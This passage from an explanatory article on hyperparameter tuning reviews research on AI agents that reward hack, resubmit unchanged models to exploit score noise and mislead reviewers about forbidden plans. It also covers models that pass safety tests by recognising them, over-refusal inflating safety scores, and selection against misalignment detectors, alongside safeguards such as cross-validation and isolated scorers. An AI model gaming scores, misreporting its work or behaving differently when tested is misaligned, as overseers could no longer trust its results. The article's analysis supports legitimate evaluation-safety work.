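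Two language models judged the finished programs and classified 57.1% of runs as reward hacking. The rate was 82.5% for the task with repeated sources, 72.5% for one with near-duplicate records, and 16.3% for one with random labels. A warning against such shortcuts lowered the overall rate by only 6.2 percentage points. Most of the drop came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell by 24.4 points, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose by 8.3.

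But the judges were also instructed to count ordinary optimisation that settled on a flawed proxy. A classical tuner that compared models by the public score would have chosen the lookup too, and nobody would call that cheating. Agents that did not get the warning were not explicitly told that the program would have to work on new sources, and using every column in a dataset is normal practice.

Prasad and colleagues therefore had another model look for signs of awareness in the runs that both judges had classified as hacking. Six of the seven agents showed some awareness in at least 88% of these runs, but this includes runs in which the agent only described the shortcut as a good strategy. DeepSeek V4 Pro did this in 77.9% of its hacking runs and explicitly questioned the method's validity in 1.1%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 43.2% and 34.7%. The 34.7% figure is the strongest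 evidence that an agent took the shortcut knowingly, because in those runs it raised the objection itself and submitted the program anyway. METR likewise found in 2025 that models used cheating strategies during tasks but disavowed them when asked about them.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how often reward hacking happens during tuning. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods to make other language models behave better. The agents never saw the test examples, and a separate program did the scoring. One monitor read each method's code before training and rejected forbidden data sources, and another checked that the code matched the written description.

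After the runs, another monitor searched the agents' full records, including their written reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed every suspicious case. It confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance. One agent described this as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Ten methods used training data that imitated the format of the tests, and in eight the agent tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. Some methods fell into more than one group.

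The figures of 2.4% and 57.1% come from very different setups. Prasad and colleagues planted a shortcut in every task and left the public test labels where the agents could read them, while Chen and colleagues hid the tests and blocked many forbidden methods before they could run. The lower figure also includes only what the monitor detected. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent might manipulate the evaluation and leave less clear evidence.

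A classical tuner overtunes by accident when it draws a lucky score, whereas these agents resubmitted deliberately to exploit noise in the scores. The effect on the leaderboard is the same, and one of the lucky reruns reached the top three. Chen and colleagues also point out that their best results are each the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores, so they would be somewhat inflated even if no agent had cheated.

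## What happens when the tuning score is a safety or fairness test?

A developer can also score settings by testing whether the resulting model is safe. Researchers call a language model misaligned if it has aims or habits its developers don't want, such as deceiving users, and they have built many tests for this.

A developer can train a model on a safety or fairness test, or use the test only to choose which finished model to keep, as a tuner does. In the second case, a faulty test can affect the weights only through the choice of setting.

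### Choosing among finished models

Matt MacDermott argues in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (2025) that using a misalignment test to choose among finished models is much safer than training against it. Suppose 90% of a developer's training ideas produce misaligned models, and a test correctly classifies 90% of aligned models and 90% of misaligned ones. Suppose also that a small change to a misaligned model's weights would let it pass. If the developer adds a penalty for failing the test, training will probably make that small change, and a model that passes is still about 90% likely to be misaligned. If the developer instead tests only finished models and discards the failures, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned models pass out of every 100, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned.

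MacDermott compares this to giving a prize to someone who speaks French. Asking strangers to translate a sentence is a good way to find a French speaker, but if the sentence is announced on a poster in advance, anyone can look up the translation.

A model that passes is less likely to be misaligned when a larger share of runs produce aligned models. Suppose 10% of runs produce misaligned models, and the detector flags 90% of those and 5% of the others. Out of 1,000 runs, 10 misaligned and 855 aligned models pass, so a model that passes has about a 1.2% chance (10/865) of being misaligned. If the runs are independent, this chance is the same whether the first model passes or the developer discards 20 models before one passes.

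A weak detector helps much less. If only 1% of models are aligned, and aligned models are twice as likely to pass as the others, a model that passes has a 2% chance of being aligned. MacDermott suggests combining several independent detectors. Seven detectors of this quality would multiply the odds by 128 and raise the chance to 56%. If they all make the same mistakes, however, the other six add nothing to the first.

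### Runs that fail for the same reason

One commenter replied to MacDermott that training ideas probably succeed or fail together, since alignment may be easy or hard in general. A longer reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, adds that successive runs often differ only in a few hyperparameters. This is usual in tuning, and it changes the calculation a lot.

Suppose the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that every run will produce a misaligned model and a 90% chance that none will. If the first model passes the same detector, it has a 1.2% chance of being misaligned, as before. But if the first model fails and the second passes, the second has a 17% chance of being misaligned, and a model that passes after two failures has a 79% chance. Each failure is evidence that all the runs share a problem, so a developer who keeps retraining until a model passes may only be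 waiting for the detector to make a mistake. MacDermott agreed that selection helps only if some ideas work and others don't.

The longer reply also disputes the claim that training on a detector is always worse. By Bayes' rule,

odds of alignment after passing = odds before the test × (share of aligned models that pass / share of misaligned models that pass).

For the detector above, this is 9 × 9.5, or 85.5 to 1. Training on the detector might teach every model to pass, which would reduce the last factor from 9.5 to 1. Training would still give a better result if it also cut the share of misaligned models from 10% to less than 1.2%.

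*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) reports experiments in which using a lie detector to help label training data made some models honest and taught others to evade the detector. According to the paper, this method is safest when the detector catches over 90% of lies and training keeps the model close to a trusted, honest one.

### Choosing settings by their pass rate

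MacDermott acknowledges that developers normally use earlier results to decide what to try next, and look for the highest score rather than any score above a threshold. He still expects much less overfitting than from direct training. Schneider and colleagues found mostly small amounts of overtuning, which supports his expectation if noise is the only flaw in the score. But a detector can also have systematic blind spots, and a tuner may favour settings that produce misaligned models that the detector misses.

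Suppose a tuner trains many models under each of three settings and ranks the settings by the share of models that pass. Setting A is the example above. Setting B produces misaligned models half the time but makes them look just like aligned ones. Setting C reduces misalignment from 10% to 1%.

| Setting | Misaligned models | Misaligned models that pass | Aligned models that pass | Overall pass rate | Passing models that are misaligned |
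|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 10% | 95% | 86.5% | 1.2% |
| B | 50% | 95% | 95% | 95.0% | 50% |
| C | 1% | 10% | 95% | 94.2% | 0.1% |

The tuner picks B, even though C is far safer. More testing makes the mistake more likely. With 100 runs each, B already has a higher pass rate than A about 98% of the time.

The 1.2% figure assumes that the detector always misses 10% of misaligned models, but the miss rate can differ between settings. A tuner starting from setting A could raise the pass rate to 95% either by eliminating misalignment or by making 95% of the misaligned models pass, and the pass rate alone wouldn't show which had happened.

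Real detectors miss some kinds of lies more often than others. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. The detector separated lies the model had been prompted to tell from truthful answers almost perfectly, but barely distinguished spontaneous lies from the truth. A setting that led to more spontaneous lies and fewer prompted ones could therefore score as safer on this detector, even if the model was never trained against it. The paper did not compare settings this way.

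### Searches scored by safety benchmarks

The closest experimental evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, whose AI agents proposed training methods to make other models behave better. The agents normally had to improve three to five benchmarks at once for each type of failure. In a separate experiment, a team of agents optimised for a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is reading. The best method closed 70.9% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. On two related benchmarks that the team had not optimised for, the method closed 2.0% of the gap in one case and widened it by 11.9% in the other.

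Chen and colleagues repeated the test with three benchmarks for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Eight agents optimised each benchmark. The median agent's best method closed 69.3%, 24.2% or 79.2% of the gap, depending on the benchmark. But when the researchers tested each benchmark's best method on three other benchmarks, the average score hardly changed.

A model can also do well on these benchmarks by refusing harmless requests, so the researchers rejected methods that made it refuse too much. On two of the benchmarks, the rejected methods closed far more of the gap than the accepted ones: 80.1% versus 28.6% on one, and 95.2% versus 43.1% on the other. In the worst case, the model complied with only 6% of harmless requests. A tuner that used only the safety score would probably have picked one of the rejected methods.

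Optimising several benchmarks together gave better results. For all ten types of failure in the study, the top method also improved the model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. For two of these types, Chen and colleagues also tested methods from different parts of the leaderboard with Petri, a tool in which one language model tests another in long conversations. Lower Petri scores indicate safer behaviour.

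| Method's place on the leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| A tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Top | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Almost all the improvement came in the lower half of the leaderboard. The top method for deception did no better than the middle one, though the difference is within the margin of error. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods per failure, so they can't tell whether the gains stop or slow down. Their results show no clear reversal at the top like the one that followed longer searches in the Glucose case.

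In a larger experiment, agents spent a week improving a model with 32 billion parameters on ten safety measures at once. The researchers rejected any version that refused harmless requests significantly more often than the original. The highest-scoring version reached 48.0 on a scale where 100 is perfect, but it failed this check. The best accepted version scored 21.6.

The accepted version also only just passed the check for excessive refusals. The lower end of its confidence interval was 1.024, the same as the limit. For a model with 72 billion parameters, the lower end was 1.004 and the limit was 1.005. Both searches had used nearly all the room that the check left for measurement error, so the selected versions may refuse slightly too much.

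In the same study, Claude Sonnet 5 also used Petri safety audits to select training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. It tried over 50 training sets, and the best produced an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of selection. The agents knew which benchmarks they were optimising and wrote training methods to address the failures those benchmarks measured, so a method could fit a benchmark through training even though the agents never saw its questions. No published experiment appears to have trained a large pool of models without reference to a safety test, used the test to select from larger and larger groups, and measured the winners' safety independently.

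The AI developer Anthropic warned on its Alignment Science Blog in 2025 that trial and error against the same tests would create selection pressure that undermines those tests. Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, tried to model this with artificial populations in which the models that scored best on a test had the most descendants. Each model was a collection of beliefs, and a belief counted as deceptive if it helped on the test but had a harmful effect. When 10% of the starting beliefs came from a deceptive group, about 32% ended up deceptive.

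This overstates the effect of selection, because the final figure also counts deceptive beliefs from the other groups, some of which were probably there from the start. Stronger selection also made little difference to the final share of deceptive beliefs in the basic version. How closely test results matched true value mattered most. The simulation illustrates how selection could spread bad traits that pass a test, but it can't show how often this happens with real models.

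### Passing by recognising the test

A language model may behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that OpenAI's o3 model went from mentioning being tested 2% of the time to over 20% during a phase of training meant to improve its capabilities. Test recognition can therefore vary between versions of a model even if nobody trains on the safety test, and a developer who picks the version with the best safety score may accidentally select for test recognition.

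Suppose that under a variant of setting A, half of the misaligned models recognise the test and always pass, while the detector still catches 90% of the other misaligned models. The pass rate rises from 86.5% to 91%, so the tuner ranks the variant above setting A, but the share of passing models that are misaligned rises from 1.2% to 6%.

Test recognition has affected at least one real safety result. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes tests that Anthropic ran in 2025 on a model that almost never misbehaved. When researchers suppressed the model's internal activity associated with recognising tests, it misbehaved more. This suggests that recognition had improved the original score, although the suppression could also have changed other behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes another case, in which an outside evaluator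 declined to assess a model's alignment because the model said too often that it was being tested.

This can happen without any intent to deceive, since a model may just have learned to behave well on prompts that look like tests. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that observing behaviour during the test isn't enough to distinguish this from a deliberate strategy. The tuner would select the model in either case.

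Chen and colleagues tried to prevent this in their larger experiments by rejecting models that showed more signs of recognising the audit than the original did. The strongest sign they used was a model stating, unprompted, that it was being tested. A model that recognised the audit without mentioning it could still pass, so a long search under this rule might select for not mentioning the audit as well as for better behaviour. Chen and colleagues don't report whether this happened.

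### Equal treatment that helps nobody

A model that refuses almost everything can look safe while being useless. Fairness measures have a similar weakness, because a tuner can make two groups more equal by treating the better-off group worse. *Can Fairness be Automated?* (Weerts, Pfisterer and colleagues, 2023) discusses this problem in a review of tuners that optimise fairness as well as accuracy.

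One common fairness measure, demographic parity, requires a model to select the same share of each group, such as for job interviews. Another, equalised odds, requires equal error rates across groups, including the false positive rate, which is the share of people the model wrongly flags. A tuner can limit the difference between groups or search for the best available trade-offs between fairness and accuracy.

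Suppose a city uses a model to flag benefit claims for fraud checks, and two groups have equal numbers of honest claimants. The settings below differ only in how many honest claimants the model flags.

| Setting | Wrongly flagged in group 1 | Wrongly flagged in group 2 | Difference | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8% | 20% | 12 points | 14.0% |
| B | 20% | 20% | 0 points | 20.0% |
| C | 13% | 16% | 3 points | 14.5% |

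A tuner that considers only the average picks A. If the difference can't exceed five points, it picks C, which helps group 2 at some cost to group 1. But if it never tries C, it picks B, which harms group 1 without helping group 2. The measure doesn't distinguish between these ways of reducing the difference, so the result depends on what else the tuner optimises and which settings it tries.

Weerts and colleagues present this kind of levelling down as a theoretical possibility and did not measure it in tuners. They repeat an example from Dwork and colleagues in which an employer satisfies demographic parity by interviewing the least qualified women. The selection rates are equal, but those women are unlikely to get the job. Weerts and colleagues doubt that a tuner that also optimises accuracy would choose such an extreme solution, but think subtler versions could be hard to notice.

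The groups are often small, which also makes the measured differences noisy. Suppose a model wrongly flags 10% of a large group and 20% of a small one, and the validation data include only 50 honest claimants from the small group. The measured difference will fall within a five-point limit about 19% of the time. If ten settings all had this flaw and their errors were independent, at least one would appear to meet the limit about 88% of the time. Weerts and colleagues warn that a model chosen on validation data may violate the constraint on new data.

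Tuning for fairness can still work well. Weerts and colleagues describe experiments by Perrone and colleagues in which ordinary learning algorithms, tuned under a fairness constraint, did as well as or better than algorithms designed to be fair. Cruz and colleagues improved fairness measures with a small loss of accuracy. In face recognition, Dooley and colleagues found that searching over network designs and hyperparameters gave better combinations of fairness and accuracy than existing methods for reducing bias.

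Perrone and colleagues also found that stronger regularisation often improved the fairness score. But Weerts and colleagues warn that very strong regularisation can produce a model that fits only the majority group. A tuner that strengthens regularisation may therefore make the model fairer, or it may just make the model less responsive to differences that matter for a minority. Error rates for each group would help show which has happened.

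Weerts and colleagues still argue for including fairness measures, because many developers currently optimise accuracy alone and even a limited measure will often be better than ignoring fairness. They see an advantage in searches that return several trade-offs instead of one winner, because the people responsible can then compare how each option would affect different groups.

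## Which safeguards work, and against which failure?

Repeating a measurement makes a tuner less likely to pick a setting that scored well by chance, but it doesn't correct a systematic flaw in the score. The right safeguard therefore depends on why the score is misleading.

### Reducing the noise

Overtuning has the best-tested remedies. Engineers can score each setting on more data, or on several splits of the same data. Five-fold cross-validation divides the data into five parts and trains five models, testing each on the part it wasn't trained on. Schneider and colleagues used their regression on 14,400 random searches to estimate how much each method helps compared with a single holdout split.

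| How each setting is scored | Models trained per setting | Odds of any overtuning | Change in test regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| One holdout split | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Five holdout splits | 5 | 0.77 | −0.0054 |
| Five-fold cross-validation | 5 | 0.75 | −0.0058 |
| Five-fold cross-validation, repeated five times | 25 | 0.62 | −0.0074 |

One round of cross-validation achieves almost 80% of the reduction in test regret that five rounds achieve, in a fifth of the computing time. Using 5,000 observations instead of 500 cuts the odds of overtuning by 47%, but extra data is often impossible to get.

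These remedies still leave a lot of overtuning. In the fitted model, CatBoost has a 72% chance of some overtuning on 500 observations. Repeated cross-validation lowers that to 62%, and also using 5,000 observations lowers it to 46%. Each remedy also reduces the typical relative size of the remaining overtuning by more than a third.

### A new split for every setting

Tuners normally score all settings on the same split, which seems the fairest comparison. In *Reshuffling Resampling Splits Can Improve Generalization of Hyperparameter Optimization*, Nagler, Schneider and colleagues (2024) tested drawing a new random split for each setting.

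Suppose the best learning rates for the review classifier are all close to 0.003, and the validation set happens to contain many reviews that models trained at those rates get wrong. If the tuner uses this same split for every setting, all the good settings look bad, and it picks one from a worse region. Reshuffling the split for each setting gives some of the good ones an easier validation set, so the tuner may still choose one of them. When a fifth of the data is used for validation, reshuffling cuts the correlation between two settings' errors to a fifth of what it is with a fixed split.

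Reshuffling can also do harm. If a difficult validation set raises every setting's error by the same amount, a fixed split ranks the settings correctly, and reshuffling adds noise. Nagler and colleagues' theory predicts a benefit when many settings are nearly equally good and their errors are only weakly correlated. It predicts almost no effect on cross-validation, which already uses every observation for validation.

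Their experiments on tabular data with two classes mostly agreed. When models were scored by ROC AUC, a reshuffled holdout gave about the same final test performance as ordinary five-fold cross-validation and required training only a fifth as many models. Random search, SMAC and HEBO all benefited, and the differences between them shrank. But with log loss and small samples, reshuffling usually made the result worse.

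Schneider and colleagues' reanalysis shows the same split. Across all the random searches, reshuffling raised the odds of overtuning by about 4%. For a single holdout scored by ROC AUC, it lowered them by 23%. In that case the tuner found better settings, but their validation scores predicted test results less well. The gap between the two widened by 0.055, because less correlated errors make the winner more likely to have scored well by luck.

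### Stopping early and choosing cautiously

Makarova and colleagues proposed a stopping rule for Bayesian optimisation that compares the improvement still possible under the surrogate model with the uncertainty in the cross-validated score. When Schneider and colleagues applied it to HEBO, the typical relative size of overtuning fell by about 24% in the runs that overtuned. They call this a fairly small benefit, partly because HEBO with cross-validation overtunes only mildly even without the rule. The rule saves computing time, but it can stop a search before it finds a better setting. It also relies on an estimate of the score's variance, and no unbiased estimator of that variance exists for cross-validation.

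Holding out a separate dataset for choosing the final configuration can make the final model worse, because it leaves less data for the search. Schneider and colleagues describe a 2018 thesis in which Lévesque found this when tuning support vector machines, an older type of classifier, on 118 datasets. Choosing by the surrogate's predicted score instead could improve the results, and it needs no extra data.

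A tuner can also deliberately choose a setting ranked below the top one. In 1997, Ng proposed estimating how many settings a search can compare before it starts fitting noise, then choosing a setting at a corresponding percentile of the ranking. This worked on noisy synthetic data but was too cautious when there was little noise.

### Measuring the winner fairly

Nested resampling estimates how well a tuning procedure works on new data. The engineer divides the data into five outer parts and sets one aside. The tuner runs a complete search on the other four, using its own inner splits, and the engineer scores the chosen setting on the part set aside. The engineer repeats this for each outer part and averages the five scores.

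Nested resampling tests the winner of each of the five searches on data that search didn't use, so selecting the winner doesn't inflate the average score. The average describes the search procedure rather than one particular setting, since the five searches may choose five different settings. Nested resampling doesn't prevent overtuning, because each search can still choose badly. If the engineer compares several tuners this way and reports the best average, that selection inflates the reported average.

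Nested resampling takes a lot of computing. A search over 100 settings with five-fold cross-validation trains 500 models. Nested resampling with five outer folds repeats that search five times, and the engineer then runs one more search on all the data to choose the final setting, for a total of about 3,000 models. A single final test set needs far less computing, but the tuner cannot use the data held out for it.

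### Reusing one validation set

An adaptive tuner can gradually fit the validation set because every score reveals something about it. The reusable holdout, which Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, introduced, limits what each answer reveals. Their procedure, Thresholdout, works as follows:

1. The analyst or tuner asks for an average, such as a model's accuracy.
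2. Thresholdout computes it on both the training set and the holdout set.
3. If the difference is below a threshold with some random noise added, Thresholdout returns the training result.
4. Otherwise, it returns the holdout result with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget is used up, it stops answering.

With enough holdout data, all the answers given before the budget runs out are probably close to the truth, however the analyst uses earlier answers to choose new questions. The number of questions allowed can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, but the number that reveal overfitting can grow only about quadratically.

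Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on data with coin-toss labels, so no classifier could be more than 50% accurate on new data. They selected variables using 10,000 holdout cases and then scored the classifier on the same cases. The ordinary holdout estimate was 63% accuracy, while Thresholdout gave a valid estimate, within a tolerance of about four points.

Thresholdout may suit hyperparameter search less well. A flexible model often has much higher accuracy on its training set than on new data, for example 99% versus 90%, so nearly every question would use up some of the budget. The guarantee still holds if a second validation set supplies the first estimate, but that takes more data.

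*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) introduced a simpler procedure for competition leaderboards. It publishes a new score only if that score beats the best published one by more than a fixed step, and otherwise repeats the old one. In the invented review-classifier search, with a step of one percentage point and scores rounded to whole points, it would publish errors of 14%, 11%, 11%, 11% and 11%. The tuner would keep the setting from round 2, whose true error is 11.0%, instead of the one from round 5, whose true error is 11.3%. It would also miss the setting from round 4, whose true error is 10.6%, because that improvement was smaller than the step.

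The Ladder guarantees only that the best published score is accurate. Blum and Hardt tested it with an attack that submits random answers and combines the ones that happen to score well. An ordinary leaderboard showed a large improvement that wasn't real, while the Ladder's scores had only a small bias. They also applied the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition, and the ranking hardly changed. There had been little overfitting in that competition, so the result is better evidence that the Ladder does little harm than that it helps.

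Blum and Hardt note that people who only ask whether a new model is clearly better than the last are in effect already using the Ladder. This may help explain why reusing a test set on Kaggle has done so little damage. The protection weakens when one person uses many accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Restarting a tuner many times on the same validation set should have a similar effect.

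Proven protection for adaptive searches takes a lot of data. Suppose an engineer wants scores accurate to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, over 500 settings. If the settings don't depend on the validation data, as in random search, about 2,000 validation cases are enough. The proven bound for the Ladder requires roughly half a million cases to guarantee that accuracy for the final best score. The bound for Thresholdout with a budget of ten requires about 65 million. These are worst-case bounds. Both procedures worked in experiments with 10,000 cases or fewer, but the proofs don't guarantee this accuracy at that size.

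### When the search decides which algorithm wins

People also use hyperparameter searches to compare algorithms. Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, show how the choice of search space can determine the result. They reproduced a well-known experiment in which Adam, a popular training algorithm, did worse than simpler ones on an image task when the search tuned only the learning rate. When they also tuned ε, a constant in Adam's update formula, Adam did as well as the simpler algorithms. With a large ε, Adam behaves almost like one of them, so the wider search could find settings that matched its performance.

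A second example compared two training algorithms, Nesterov and heavy ball, on a language model. Nesterov did better when the search tried nine learning rates from 1 to 40, but heavy ball did better when the search tried only 10, 20, 30 and 40.

One defence is to run a large random search, divide its trials into groups, and draw a conclusion only if every group supports it. With 500 trials per algorithm in ten groups of 50, a researcher would conclude that Adam is better only if Adam's best trial won in all ten groups. If it won in only nine, the researcher would draw no conclusion about which algorithm is better.

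Cooper and colleagues prove that this defence prevents contradictory conclusions within a given amount of computing time, provided that the permitted searches don't differ too much from one another. The proof doesn't guarantee that the conclusion is true. For example, if every trial leaves ε at its default, all ten groups can wrongly agree that Adam is worse. The defence therefore works against a lucky search but not against a search space that omits an important parameter. It also uses many more trials and may give no answer. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) adds that a defended procedure always exists, but that whether an efficient one exists depends on the task.

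### Finding a flaw in the score

None of these statistical methods detects score exploitation, because the winning setting also scores well on new data. A second measure can detect the exploitation if it doesn't share the first measure's flaw. Checking the solver's answers exposed the Glucose bug, and a panel of stronger models exposed false credit in training that used lists of criteria for scoring.

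In the calculation with flawed settings, 1% of settings have a true value of −5 but outscore all the others. Suppose the engineer uses a second measure as a check and keeps the highest-scoring setting that passes. The check accepts every sound setting and catches 90% of the flawed ones. After 100 settings, it lowers the chance of keeping a flawed one from 63% to 10% and raises the expected true value from −2.5 to +1.1. After 500 settings, the chance is 39% even with the check, and the expected true value is −0.7. A good check therefore delays the failure, but a long enough search still finds a flawed setting that passes.

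This assumes that the check catches or misses each flawed setting independently. If they all have the same bug and the check cannot detect it, the check catches none of them. A tuner can also learn to satisfy the second measure if that measure is part of the search. For example, the searches scored by safety benchmarks went almost to the limit set by the refusal check. It is safer to keep one measure out of the search and apply it only to a few finalists, though that measure has to be built and run, and it may wrongly reject some good settings.

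Engineers can also inspect winning settings whose improvement seems implausibly large. The Glucose record prompted a conversation with the developers that revealed the bug, and a score better than perfect would have been a warning sign for the memorised Quran verses. But ProbSAT's 1,500-fold improvement was apparently real, and a bug that saves 5% of the runtime wouldn't attract attention. Nobody appears to have measured what share of exploits such inspections catch. Because they take an expert's time, it makes sense to do them just before a setting goes into use, however small its lead.

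A smaller search budget lowers the chance of finding a rare flaw. In the same model, it is best to stop after seven settings, but an engineer could calculate this only by knowing how common and how harmful the flaws are. If there are no flaws, stopping at ten settings instead of 500 halves the expected true value. Small budgets also offer little protection against language-model agents, which can find a flaw almost at once.

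An engineer can choose at random from the top-scoring tenth of settings instead of taking the top one. With 500 random settings, that tenth contains 50, of which about five are flawed, so the chance of choosing a flawed one is about 10%. The expected true value is then +0.6, compared with −5.0 for taking the top setting. Adding the check that catches 90% of flawed settings raises the +0.6 to +1.2. If no settings were flawed, however, choosing from the top tenth would reduce the expected true value from 2.15 to 1.24.

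A longer random search doesn't increase the 10% risk, because flawed settings remain 1% of the total. An adaptive tuner can remove this protection by filling the top tenth with variants of one flawed setting. The calculation makes the method worth testing, but no one appears to have published a tuning experiment that tests it. When engineers already know about a flaw, they can address it more directly by correcting the score or forbidding the settings responsible.

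### Keeping the scorer out of reach

Measurement interference requires a way to affect the scorer, so the main safeguard is to remove that access. For a solver, measuring the runtime from outside the solver may be enough. A coding agent needs stricter separation. The agent can submit its program to a scorer on another machine, which holds the test labels, runs the program in a separate process and returns only a score. Write-protecting the scoring file may not be enough, since Sakana AI's search found a memory exploit in the evaluation code.

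The evidence for isolation is encouraging but indirect. In the Quran experiments, the researchers isolated the runs but made other changes at the same time, so isolation may not be what stopped the memorising. Chen and colleagues used hidden tests and a separate scorer, and confirmed cheating in only 2.4% of methods. Running the same agents on the same tasks with and without isolation would test its effect directly.

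Isolation alone doesn't prevent agents from resubmitting an unchanged model, which accounted for most of that cheating. A scorer could prevent this by storing the first result for each model and returning it every time. An agent could get around this by making a trivial change to the model, so requiring a minimum improvement, as the Ladder does, would still be useful.

Isolation takes engineering work and slows debugging, because the agent gets less information about its failures. It can also hide errors in the score that an agent would otherwise report, such as the wrong label in the Quran study. A person can look for such errors instead by reviewing a sample of the test data before the search begins.

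The tuner should also have no access to the final test data until the search is over. A test on 1,000 reviews measures an error rate of 10% to within about two percentage points, and the tuner can't use those reviews to choose settings. Even with a perfectly isolated scorer, the tuner will recommend turning off a database's protection against data loss if the score measures only speed.

The table matches each safeguard to the failure it addresses.

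| Safeguard | Works against | Doesn't solve | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| More data or repeated cross-validation | Overtuning | Systematic flaws | More labelled data, or up to 25 models per setting |
| New split for every setting | Overtuning with a single holdout | Systematic flaws | Worse results in some cases, especially with log loss |
| Early stopping | Overtuning, slightly | Flaws found before the search stops | Missed improvements |
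| Nested resampling | An inflated estimate of the winner's performance | A bad choice of setting | About six times as many models |
| Reusable holdout or Ladder | Adaptive fitting to the validation set | Systematic flaws | Less feedback, and very large datasets for proven guarantees |
| Agreement between groups of trials | Contradictory conclusions about algorithms | Important parameters missing from the search | Many more trials, and possibly no conclusion |
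| Independent second measure | Score exploitation | Flaws that both measures share | Building and running the measure |
| Inspection of winners | Conspicuous score exploitation | Small or well-hidden flaws | Expert time |
| Smaller search budget | Rare flaws | Common or easily found flaws | Missed improvements |
| Random choice among good settings | Rare flaws, in theory | Flaws common among the top settings | Lower performance when the score is sound |
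| Isolated scorer and test data | Measurement interference | A score that measures the wrong thing | Engineering work and less feedback |
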